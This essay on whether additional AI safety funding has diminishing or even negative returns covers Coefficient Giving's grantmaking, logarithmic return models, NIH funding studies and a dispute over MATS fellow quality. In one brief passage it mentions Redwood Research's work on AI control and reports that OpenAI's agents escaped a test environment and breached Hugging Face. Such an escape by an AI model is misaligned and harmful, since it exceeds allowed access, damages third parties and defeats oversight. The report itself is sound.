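# Diminishing and negative returns to additional AI safety funding

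## The argument that more money would not have helped

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether people misuse it, for example to design a pathogen, or it acts in ways its developers cannot control. Much of the work outside the AI companies depends on charitable donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

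Coefficient Giving has always divided its money among causes. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That money went to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the community around effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, about as much as it expected to give in AI grants that year.

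Critics charge that this left AI safety underfunded. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 the funder saw at least a 10% chance that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution would arrive by 2036, and that it already worried about the dangers. Critics argue that a funder with those beliefs should not have treated AI as one cause among several. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, described "surprisingly little funding / support for technical AI safety" and guessed that the funder had one full-time grantmaker (a person who finds and assesses grants) on the subject.

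The reply is that extra money would have achieved little or done harm. This is a claim about the marginal return, which is the good done by the next dollar, rather than the average return on all dollars spent. A funder can therefore be rightly proud of its past grants even if it was also right to stop where it did.

### Who has made the reply

*Worldview Diversification (2016)*, published that December, made an early version of the argument about causes in general. In it, Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, which he then led, backed several moral outlooks at once, including some that give great weight to the suffering of chickens. He granted that there was a case for putting everything behind the single best guess, but argued that diversifying gave Open Philanthropy the chance to be a transformative funder in several fields, where it might otherwise "focus exclusively on one and get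 rapidly diminishing returns". This was a forecast, since Open Philanthropy had been making AI safety grants for about a year and had not come close to testing how much money the field could absorb.

Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, mostly agreed with the complaint about "surprisingly little funding" and said a shortage of staff had held back grantmaking. He added that when his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few "excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found. This is evidence that more money would not have helped, but it is weaker than it sounds because people seldom prepare a project for a funder who has nobody to read the proposal. The shortage of ready projects may be partly a result of low funding.

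The clearest recent statement came in May 2026 from Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving. In the comments on Muehlhauser (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, someone who sometimes assesses grants for another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that they said could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several general reasons why such groups might still be short of money. Some want more of their funding to come from other donors. Some are waiting for a grantmaker to have time for them. Others could spend more "in net-positive ways, but not above our ROI bar", the bar being the lowest expected value per dollar at which the funder will still make a grant. Only the last reason is about what the money would achieve, and there Muehlhauser accepts that it would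 do good.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving also argued the other side, calling efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded" and admitting that it had been slow to expand its technical grants. It estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as to AI safety in 2024, which would put the AI figure between $450 million and $750 million. It also told prospective donors that it could typically find them grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending.

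The document is an appeal for donations, and neither number settles the dispute. The comparison with climate change is inconclusive because climate change might have too much money or AI safety too few good projects. The multiple of 2–5 compares the value of one donor's next dollar with another's, so it would be the same whether Good Ventures' next dollar did a great deal of good or very little. Still, the funder itself regrets some of its past restraint, which makes that restraint harder to defend.

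### Less useful, useless or harmful

People who say that more money "would not have helped" may mean any of three things, and how much of their argument is correct depends on which one they mean.

The mild claim is that extra money would have been less useful than the money before it. Economists call this diminishing returns, and almost any field shows them eventually. Diminishing returns alone do not justify how a funder split its money between causes. If the next dollar in AI safety did half as much good as the last one, it might still have done more than the same dollar spent on malaria nets or chicken welfare. To defend the split, the funder has to show that the other causes offered more, which depends on moral judgements, such as how much a chicken matters, as well as on facts about AI safety.

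A stronger claim is that extra money would have been useless, in which case the split did AI safety no harm. The closest thing to a documented case is money that nobody has time to direct. Muehlhauser writes that when his team hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. But that money is still available the year after, and hiring more grantmakers would fix the problem, so the shortage of grantmakers limits how fast money can be spent more than how useful it is.

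The strongest claim is that extra money would have had a negative marginal return, doing more harm than good. If so, AI safety was better off because the funder had other interests. Part of the support for this claim comes from the funder's early doubts. Berger and Oehlsen quote Muehlhauser wondering in 2020 whether tighter regulation of AI would reduce catastrophic risk or raise it, for instance by shifting development to countries with lower safety standards. That uncertainty was a reason to go slowly.

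Further support comes from people unhappy with what donors funded. One commenter under Muehlhauser's post called the funder's grant to OpenAI, now one of the leading AI companies, "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe (2026) recalls the months when money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX poured into effective altruism, before the exchange collapsed in 2022. To Rowe, the "lowering of the bar" that followed the influx felt like a decay of the community's norms.

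People often cite evidence for one of these claims in support of another. A proposal that falls below the bar shows that the next dollar would be less useful there, but people cite it as though the field had run out of uses for money. The OpenAI grant may show that one large gift did harm, but this is evidence that the next dollar would have done harm only if that dollar was going to a similar place. Rowe's memory of the FTX period concerns money that arrived very suddenly, and a slower increase of the same size might have gone differently.

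People also conflate different periods when they discuss this argument. Berger and Oehlsen say that the field was so young in 2015 that there were few obvious things to fund, but that they saw many more by 2025. The same defence of the funder's restraint could therefore be sound for 2016 but fail for 2023.

### What the money buys and who pays

Technical research, the part of the field closest to engineering, includes tests of what AI systems can do, methods for training them to behave as intended, and safeguards for when the training fails. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, works on "control", or keeping safeguards effective even if an AI system tries to get around them. The technology news site TNW reported in September 2026 that Coefficient Giving had granted Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a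 company that hosts AI models. Redwood was one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in to analyse the incident.

Policy work produces proposals and information for governments. Coefficient Giving has paid the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security to study, among other things, rules enforced by AI chips themselves and ways to protect AI models from theft. Field-building brings people into AI safety. BlueDot Impact has taught online courses to more than 4,500 people. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, and by its own count 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

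Advocacy, meaning lobbying and public campaigns, differs from the rest because who the donor is affects the result. A conservative group in Washington gains credibility from conservative donors, and a group working on European policy gains it from European ones. Coefficient Giving cites this as a reason to want more funders, and notes that some conservative groups may not suit Good Ventures at all. An organisation can therefore gain little from another dollar from Good Ventures even when it would gain a lot from a dollar from someone else. Whether AI safety could have used more money depends on which work it would have funded and who would have given it.

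Three kinds of funder support this work. Good Ventures is the largest philanthropic funder, but Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation also directed more than $200 million from other donors that year, across all its causes. Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors or give independently.

AI companies pay for safety research on their own systems. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Governments fund bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers at companies and government institutes do not need a philanthropist's grant, which limits how much of the field any donor could have harmed by giving too little or too much.

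### The sums in late 2026

Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving to move around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, several times what it gave two years earlier. Since then, it has become clear that far more money may become available. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away much of their wealth, and the company has announced its own charitable fund. OpenAI's controlling nonprofit holds a stake of similar size, as Olson (2026) describes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

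| Money | Amount | When it can be spent | Tied to AI safety? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures' AI grants | About $1 billion | During 2026 | Yes | Muehlhauser |
| Anthropic founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the listing price | A pledge, to be met over time | No | Pollard |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, or $75 billion at the listing valuation | Subject to stockholders' approval | No | Anthropic |
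| Anthropic employees' shares | No reliable total | For many staff, mostly not before spring 2027 | No, each employee chooses | Pollard |
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake | About $130 billion | Held as shares in OpenAI | No | Olson |

Good Ventures' $1 billion is about 0.3% of the three large holdings combined, and it is the only entry in the table that is both meant for AI and available this year. The Anthropic fund looks like an unlikely source of money for AI safety groups. The company says the fund could donate to traditional nonprofits, pay particular populations directly and help workers displaced by AI, and it rules out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political giving. Pollard reports that at least one of the founders plans to give within weeks to a US government savings programme for children.

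Estimates of the total new giving are correspondingly rough. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that charitable assets total about $370 billion, enough for $37–100 billion of giving a year. Chuzeville then models how much owners can turn into cash, how fast they will give, and how much they will give to AI safety. TNW notes that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, presents its own growth plans as a projection that depends on both companies' listings, with no commitment behind it.

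But even 1% of the pledge by Anthropic's founders, if given to AI safety in a single year, would match everything Good Ventures expected to spend on AI in 2026. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because elections pass and governments settle their positions on AI. If that is right, a large increase in donations later would not make up for earlier shortages, and it could still be more than the field can use well when it comes.

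Extra money for AI safety could do less good than earlier money, no good, or harm, in six main ways. It may pay for weaker research, once the best people and projects have what they need. It may raise salaries, which makes existing work more expensive and may attract people who care less about the goal. It may overwhelm the few grantmakers who can tell good proposals from bad ones. It may replace money that a company, a government or another donor would have spent anyway. It may speed up AI development, if research meant to make systems safer also makes them more powerful. And it may pay for safety-washing, in which companies present token efforts or more capable products as progress on safety.

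## How the value of the next dollar falls and can turn negative

If a funder ranks every possible AI safety grant by the good it would do per dollar and funds the best ones first, later grants will do less good per dollar than earlier ones, even if everyone in the field works as well as ever. How steeply the returns fall depends on how well the funder can rank. If it picked projects at random, its hundredth grant would do as much good on average as its first, so a steep decline is partly a sign that the funder chose its early grants well.

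Money also buys some things much faster than others. A research group can rent computing power in an afternoon, but it may need years to train a newcomer to supervise others. If a field's budget doubles while its number of mentors, managers and grant evaluators stays the same, each of them has to spread their attention over twice as much work. The biologist Bruce Alberts described this problem in 1985, arguing that a scientist can direct only so much research and that heavily funded labs were less productive and worse places to train (recounted in Wahls 2018, *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*). The problem eases as newcomers become mentors themselves, so $500 million spread over five years should buy more than $500 million spent in one.

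Projects can also duplicate each other. If a group builds a test for deceptive behaviour in AI models without knowing that another group has just finished one, the second test serves only as an independent check. That can be quite valuable, but usually less so than the original test. Duplication becomes more common as the number of groups grows, unless someone keeps track of who is doing what.

### The logarithmic curve

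A common way to put falling returns into numbers is a logarithmic curve. If B is the budget and V is the good it does, then

V = k ln(B)

where the constant k measures how productive the field is. The marginal return is the slope of this curve, k/B. Doubling the budget therefore halves the value of the next dollar. Each doubling also adds the same amount of good (about 0.69k), whether the budget goes from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

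Open Philanthropy has written that its staff "tend to think about returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default", according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It cited a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, published through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) starts with a single problem that could take $1 million or $1 billion to solve. Someone who has no idea which should think a solution about as likely to come between $1 million and $2 million of spending as between $500 million and $1 billion. Each doubling of spending then adds about the same chance of success.

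A follow-up, Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour*, extends the argument to a whole field. A field might have ten problems that cost about $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost about $1 million each and ten that cost about $10 million each, with the hard problems no more valuable than the easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest would solve the first ten for about $1 million, the next ten for $10 million and the last ten for $100 million. Each batch does as much good as the one before but costs ten times as much, so the total good done grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

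The result does not depend much on how researchers choose their problems. Cotton-Barratt gets a similar curve if researchers know everything and always pick the project with the best ratio of benefit to cost. If they know nothing and work on every problem at once, the curve is a little flatter. In one simulation of this second strategy, with 100 problems that were each 5% harder than the last, doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that real fields would show this gap, because it arises when researchers run out of problems, and real fields tend to find new ones.

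The argument assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. This may not hold for AI safety, because a reliable way to make advanced AI do what its developers intend might be such a discovery. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning of a field, which is where AI safety was for much of the period in dispute. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a companion piece, finds support for the curve in, among other things, data on drug approvals and historical research progress. Still, the curve is best seen as a reasonable guess for someone who knows little about a field, and anyone who knows more should adjust it.

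### Adding a harm

On this curve the next dollar always adds some value, because k/B shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The return can turn negative only if the model also includes a harm. If each dollar does h units of harm, perhaps by speeding up AI development, the net value of the budget is k ln(B) − hB. The next dollar is then worth k/B − h, which is negative once B exceeds k/h.

As an example with invented numbers, let k be $400 million and h be 0.5, so that every dollar does half a unit of harm as well as any good it does.

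| Yearly budget | Next dollar, before harm | Next dollar, after harm | Net good compared with a $40 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 10 | 9.5 | 0 |
| $140 million | 2.9 | 2.4 | 451 million units |
| $400 million | 1 | 0.5 | 741 million units |
| $800 million | 0.5 | 0 | 818 million units |
| $1 billion | 0.4 | −0.1 | 808 million units |
| $3.65 billion | 0.1 | −0.4 | About 0 |

Once the budget reaches $800 million, the next dollar does more harm than good. Raising the budget from $800 million to $1 billion does only about 11 million units of net harm, and the whole increase from $40 million to $1 billion still does about 808 million units of net good. A critic of the latest grants and a defender of the whole expansion could therefore both be right. The expansion as a whole does net harm only if the budget passes about $3.65 billion, more than four times the level at which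 the next dollar becomes harmful.

In this example, spending too little is also worse than spending too much by the same amount. Spending $400 million less than the best budget loses 77 million units, while spending $400 million more loses 38 million.

A funder with other causes to support would stop much sooner. If malaria nets did 1 unit of good per dollar, the funder should switch to nets once the next AI safety dollar did less than that, which happens at about $267 million. Spending between $267 million and $800 million would still do good, but less than the same money spent on nets, like the grants Muehlhauser placed below the bar.

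One reply is that the stakes are enormous. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, summarises a calculation by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who concludes that the United States should spend at least $290 billion a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if it cares only about people alive today. Higher stakes do strengthen the case for funding AI safety over malaria nets. If averting a catastrophe is twice as important as the funder thought, k doubles, and if the harm in h is also a higher chance of catastrophe, h doubles too. The point at which the funder should switch to nets then rises from $267 million to $400 million, but the next dollar still turns harmful at $800 million. An appeal to the stakes therefore helps answer the objection that the money was better spent elsewhere, but does little to answer the objection that it would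 have backfired.

The budget at which the next dollar turns harmful also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* describes a family of curves on which the value of the next dollar is proportional to B^−η, where B is the budget. The logarithmic curve is the case where η is 1. In 2021 Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's grants, so doubling the budget cuts the value of the next dollar by only 23%. With this flatter curve and the same starting point and harm, the next dollar in the invented example would turn harmful at a budget of about $118 billion.

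A flatter curve makes sense for global health, where a charity can often repeat its work in another district. Research offers fewer chances to do this. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt leaned towards the logarithmic curve for research breakthroughs but acknowledged that a flatter one might describe the available grants, since there could be "lots and lots of opportunities to fund mediocre research". Any estimate of the budget at which AI safety spending turns harmful therefore depends on a guess about the shape of the curve.

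The constant h is also a simplification. Some harms come from a single bad grant, which a funder can avoid without shrinking its budget. Others depend on how fast the budget grows, and a curve based only on the budget's size does not capture this.

### Why returns can rise at first

At very small budgets, the next dollar may be worth more than the one before. A new research organisation has to pay for a director, legal work and computing before it produces anything, so its first $200,000 may achieve nothing and its next $200,000 a great deal. A research field also needs a critical mass, because a lone researcher has nobody to check their work and a student is unlikely to choose a subject in which no university is hiring.

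The best numbers on how the value of an extra dollar changes with funding come from biomedical research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Wahls reports that the return on an extra dollar, measured by citations, peaks when a lead scientist receives about $400,000 a year from NIH. At half or double that amount, the return is about 25–40% of the peak. Wahls presumes that scientists at the lower end lack the staff to be productive.

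Other evidence is weaker. *Big Science vs. Little Science*, a study of Canadian researchers, found hints that grants below about $16,000–25,000 a year made no difference to a researcher's impact, but the sample was too small to confirm this. *Research groups* notes that reports of an ideal group size have limited statistical support, and that most studies find output per member stays flat or falls as groups grow.

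If each additional dollar for AI safety was still adding more value than the last in 2016, disappointing early grants were a poor reason to hold back, because the funder would have needed to spend more to learn what the field could do.

### When the curve itself moves

Suppose the budget in the example rises from $40 million to $140 million over several years, and the newest grants look as good as the old ones did. Returns may still have diminished, with a rise in the whole curve offsetting the decline. For the next dollar to keep its value of 10, k would have to grow from $400 million to $1.4 billion.

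Progress in AI could plausibly raise the value of the next dollar of safety funding. More capable models give researchers real behaviour to study, where they once had mostly theory, and governments that see the technology working start asking for advice. Progress could also lower that value if AI companies solve the easier problems themselves or if methods developed on older systems stop working on newer ones.

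Berger and Oehlsen describe a field with far more to fund in 2025 than in 2015, and so a rise in the curve of returns to funding. Their account doesn't show what twice as much money would have done in either year, which is the question in dispute.

Funders spend more when they see more worth funding, so high-spending years tend to have better opportunities. A chart of results against spending will therefore make extra money look more useful than it is.

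The error can go the other way as well. Scannell reports that drug research produced roughly a hundred times fewer new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar in 2010 than in 1950. Some of that fall may have come from companies using up the easier ideas, which would be movement along the curve. But much else about medicine changed in those sixty years, and the totals alone don't show how much each cause contributed. New drugs per dollar have risen a little since 2010, though partly because companies have turned to rarer diseases, where each drug helps fewer patients.

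To measure the slope of the curve, one needs extra money that arrived for reasons unrelated to how good the opportunities were.

### What extra NIH money bought

At the NIH, panels of scientists score grant applications, and each institute generally funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. An application just above the cutoff is much like one just below it, so comparing what the two applicants go on to do gives a fair measure of what the grant achieved.

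Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this cutoff in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011) to study people who applied for the agency's standard research grants between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren attributed this small effect to many of the losing applicants finding money elsewhere and continuing their research. If so, the result shows how easily one funder can replace another, but little about how productive the research was.

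*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, found a similar pattern among applicants for early-career medical grants. Successful applicants went on to raise more research money than unsuccessful ones, but they did not publish more or receive more citations.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) got around the problem of replacement money in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* by looking at whole areas of research. They divided the NIH's spending into areas, each defined by a disease, a scientific approach and a year. By chance, some areas had more applications just above the funding cutoff than just below it. They took the applications within 25 places of the cutoff and calculated how much each area would have received if half of its applications in that range had succeeded. The difference between that amount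 and what the area actually received was its "windfall", which they used to estimate the effect of extra money.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies in that area, including patents that did not cite NIH research directly. The average area had about 6 such patents per $10 million, so the extra funding seems to have been a little under half as productive as average funding. This comparison overstates the drop, because companies would have produced many of the average area's patents without the NIH. Among patents that cite NIH-funded research, the extra $10 million led to 2.3 more, compared with an average of about 3.2 per $10 million. The estimates are imprecise, and the true figure for the 2.7 estimate could be anywhere from about zero to five.

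The extra patents do not seem to have been of lower quality. Patents linked to drugs in late-stage trials or already on the market responded to the extra money at least as strongly as patents in general. More than half of the extra patents were mainly for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so a funder who counted only the intended results would have missed most of the benefit.

This is fairly good evidence that returns can diminish and still be well above zero in a field many times the size of AI safety, but it applies imperfectly to AI safety itself. The windfall went to scientists who had already written a proposal and in most cases had a laboratory ready. In AI safety, where Favaloro's colleagues found few grants ready to fund, much of the extra money would first have had to be spent creating projects. Medical research is also slow. Only 20% of the grants awarded between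 1980 and 1985 had produced research relevant to a patent within ten years, and a donor who expects transformative AI by 2036 cannot wait that long for results.

Returns fall much faster when the extra money goes to people who already have plenty. In figures that Wahls cites, a scientist's first standard NIH grant produces about five publications, while a third grant of the same size produces about one more. *Research groups* reports that Jeremy Berg, a former director at the NIH, found that labs with more than about $750,000 a year published fewer papers than labs with somewhat less. This suggests a negative return, but the NIH did not assign those budgets at random, and the richest labs may have done more expensive kinds of research.

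Wahls proposes capping how much each scientist receives and giving the rest to others. The NIH could do this because about 60,000 applicants received no research project grant from it over a five-year period. In a field without capable people waiting for a first grant, a funder with more money has to keep giving it to the same groups and accept the low returns on a third grant.

All of these studies count publications, citations or patents, which cannot measure the harm represented by h. A paper that helped create a dangerous pathogen would count as much as one that helped cure a disease. The NIH evidence therefore offers some information about how quickly k/B falls, but showing that AI safety funding does harm would require separate evidence.

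### When Congress doubled the NIH's budget

The NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2008), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, estimate that this was a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of research, or about 12% a year. According to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, biomedical scientists had not expected such a large or rapid increase, so it is closer to an experiment than most changes in research budgets.

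There is surprisingly little evidence that the increase in the NIH budget produced extra research. Sachs, in *Is the NIH budget saturated?*, compared publications with the budget and asked why more funding had not meant more papers. The number of biomedical papers from American labs kept rising at about the same rate as before 1999. Freeman and Van Reenen add that biology and medicine's share of American science and engineering papers did not grow between 1995 and 2005, although their share of the country's basic research budget did. These comparisons are crude, because papers appear years after the money and nobody knows what the trend would have been without the increase.

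*Does more money lead to more innovation?*, a working paper by Lerchenmueller (2018), offers evidence of losses from extra funding. It compared scientists who won their first major NIH grant with similar scientists who had not yet won one, both before the NIH budget doubled and towards the end of the doubling, in a sample of 14,547 people. With more money available, a first grant was followed by 14% fewer papers over five years, 16% fewer citations and 9% less novelty than expected from the comparison group. The drop was 1.7 to 3 times as large among the top fifth of scientists. Lerchenmueller attributes this to the best scientists choosing safer projects, because they no longer needed to take risks to stand out once grants became easier to win.

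That would be a real harm, and it could happen in any field where funders lower their standards. But scientists who won their grants towards the end of the doubling spent much of the next five years in the budget squeeze that followed, which may have caused some of the damage. The comparison group went through the same squeeze, which partly controls for its effect, but it may have affected scientists who had just built up a lab differently from those who had not.

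The squeeze did clear harm. Congress and the Bush administration all but froze the NIH budget after 2003, and by 2007 it was 10.9% below its 2004 peak after inflation. The NIH cut the number of lead scientists in its own labs by 9%. Between 2003 and 2006 it made 20% fewer new awards while new applications kept growing, and by 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for every award. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* puts the success rate for grants that scientists proposed themselves at about 30% in 2000 and about 15% by 2015.

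Freeman and Van Reenen blame the speed of the increase. Expanding research twice as fast costs more than twice as much, so the cheapest way to reach a larger size is to grow gradually. A boom also draws in graduate students and junior researchers, who bear much of the harm because they finish their training just as the jobs disappear. Fifteen years later, in *Doubling Down*, Sampat (2023) called the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best" and recalled the pressure to hand out each year's money. Sampat would still increase the NIH's budget, but more slowly and with some of the money set aside to study which ways of funding research work best.

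AI safety's donors have one clear advantage over the NIH, which has to spend its budget within the year. A foundation can keep its money until there is something good to spend it on, as Good Ventures does when it has too few grantmakers. But Good Ventures' AI grants grew several times over in two years, far faster than anything the NIH attempted. The field could absorb growth more easily because it started small, and a few hundred extra researchers are easier to find than tens of thousands. However, much of the money that may come next is stock in two AI companies. If its value fell sharply, the people drawn in by the boom could end up in the same position as the young biologists in 2004.

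## Whether growth lowers the quality of research

The young biologists of 2004 struggled when funding stopped growing. A boom may also cause problems while money is still coming in, because a field that adds people quickly may do worse research.

The worry is that as donors pay for more places on training programmes and in research groups, the programmes will fill them with people they would once have turned away, including some who care more about their careers than about AI safety. Experienced researchers, whose numbers grow slowly, would have less time for each newcomer. The newcomers, on short contracts, would need something to show for their next application, so they would pick projects they could finish and publish within months.

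MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, is the best place to check whether growth lowers the quality of research, because it has grown fast and keeps unusually good records. Its winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. By 2026 each cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS was moving to three cohorts a year.

On those figures, mentoring became less scarce as the programme grew, going from about three fellows per mentor to just over one. MATS also had more offers of supervision than it could use. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors wanted a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have only 80 places. The average quality of mentors may still have fallen. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, has written that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows, and if the field has only 20 outstanding mentors, a group of 100 must include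 at least 80 who are less good. But MATS has become more selective, accepting every mentor who applied in summer 2022 and only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

It is more plausible that researchers are under pressure to do quick projects. One MATS mentor thought a large majority of the projects at a recent poster session were "pretty 'shallow' investigations". The mentor blamed incentives, since a finished, recognisable piece of work helps a fellow's career most, even when the supervisor would prefer three months of thinking. Fellows also compete for funding to extend their stay. Academic science has the same problem even without rapid growth. *Risky Business*, a magazine piece from the physics research institute FQxI, reports that even forgiving colleagues prefer an actual paper to a story about a risk that failed. Growth makes the problem worse if the number of newcomers rises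 faster than the number of jobs they hope to get next.

### The average and the best

If a donor pays for 80 more ordinary researchers in a field that has ten excellent ones and ten ordinary ones, the average quality of research falls sharply. But the excellent researchers carry on as before, and the newcomers still contribute whatever they can. Returns diminish in this case without becoming negative. Growth does harm only if it damages the excellent researchers' work.

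A few people may produce most of the value in AI safety research. In its review of its summer 2023 programme, MATS considered it plausible that the top one to five scholars accounted for most of the impact. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, has described running a course for 15 people mostly for the sake of the best three, because nobody can tell beforehand who they will be.

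A bigger intake should catch more strong researchers whose ability isn't obvious early on. A senior researcher's early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers had almost the same average as later ratings of the same people, but individual scores had typically shifted by more than a point out of ten. The two who turned out strongest were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average", so a programme that admitted only people who looked exceptional at the start would have missed both.

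Growth could also make the best people harder to notice. Readers, reviewers and employers have limited time, so a good paper is harder to find among a hundred mediocre ones. In interviews about hiring in AI safety, one organisation reported 670 applications for a single post, and one interviewee described recruiters spending 30 seconds on each CV. People with good ideas but unusual backgrounds do badly in this kind of process.

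Growth can also change the field's norms. If most newcomers see AI safety as a branch of machine learning with a good mission, ambitious people will do the work that impresses machine-learning researchers. The closest thing to a measurement of this is Lerchenmueller's finding that the best biomedical scientists lost the most originality when grants became easier to win, though there are doubts about the timing.

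Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic and disputes the assumption that programmes can recruit widely and then filter. He argues that the people being filtered out will work against the filter because they think they deserve the field's resources, and that this makes every signal of ability less reliable for everyone. Kidd replied that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards. But applicants can game an application without complaining about the standards, and recruiters in the field do report CVs that match the job description too perfectly to be authentic.

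### The argument about MATS

In late 2025, after arguing that AI safety needed more people to found organisations, Kidd remarked that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka replied that it was "very very obvious" that the median participant had got worse over the last few cohorts. He wrote that by the end of a programme, half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). He thought they were perhaps better at machine learning than the early fellows, but worse contributors to the field.

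Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong, and cited MATS's acceptance rate, which fell from 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, to 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). Kidd also cited increases in mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores.

A programme's acceptance rate doesn't show whether the quality of its fellows has risen or fallen. The rate is the number of places divided by the number of applicants, so it falls whenever applications grow faster than places, whoever is applying. For example, a hypothetical programme with 30 places and 90 applicants, 45 of them strong, accepts 33% and can fill every place with a strong candidate. Three years later it has 100 places and 2,300 applicants, of whom 80 are strong. It now accepts 4.3%, and even with perfect judgement at least 20 of its fellows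 are not strong. If 400 of the applicants were strong instead, the programme could select a better cohort than before at the same 4.3% rate. Habryka went further and said that his own account predicted a falling rate, since more competition for each place means more people trying to look good on paper.

A fellow who attended in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 guessed that quality had slipped a little. By this fellow's account, the earlier cohort had a few more really impressive people, but also more who were very incompetent. Few people in either cohort were wholly preoccupied with extinction, though the fellow thought that most of the later cohort were very concerned about existential risk. The fellow attributed any decline to the earliest programmes having drawn on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, all of whom had since applied. A backlog of that kind makes early growth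 seem to do little harm to quality, but later cohorts have to be recruited from elsewhere.

Much of the disagreement is about what "quality" means. Kidd conceded that MATS mentors increasingly care more about whether a fellow can carry out research than whether the fellow has thought through AI strategy, but he thinks this is good. Habryka puts little value on extra machine-learning skill and wants people who understand the danger and can judge which problems matter. Fellows could easily have improved by Kidd's standard while getting worse by Habryka's. Whether that counts as a decline depends on what the field lacks. Kidd is right if the field has good research plans and too few people to carry them out, but people who are better at carrying out research will not help much if most of the plans are bad.

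### What mentors' ratings show

In May, MATS (2026) reviewed its selection records to redesign its autumn intake. The 31 resulting analyses are unsigned, but they use MATS's own applications, mentor evaluations and alumni surveys, which are the best available data on the dispute.

Mentors score each fellow out of ten on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The rating in the table is the average of those scores. The last column gives the correlation between that rating and the fellow's result on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

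| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating | Rated 8 or higher | Correlation with coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% | No figure |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% | 0.02 |

MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* describes the ratings as remarkably stable and reports no clear jump in quality. If anything, this understates how well the latest cohort did, since the share of fellows scoring 8 or more was nearly twice as large as in summer 2024. These figures are hard to reconcile with a continuous decline over "the last few cohorts".

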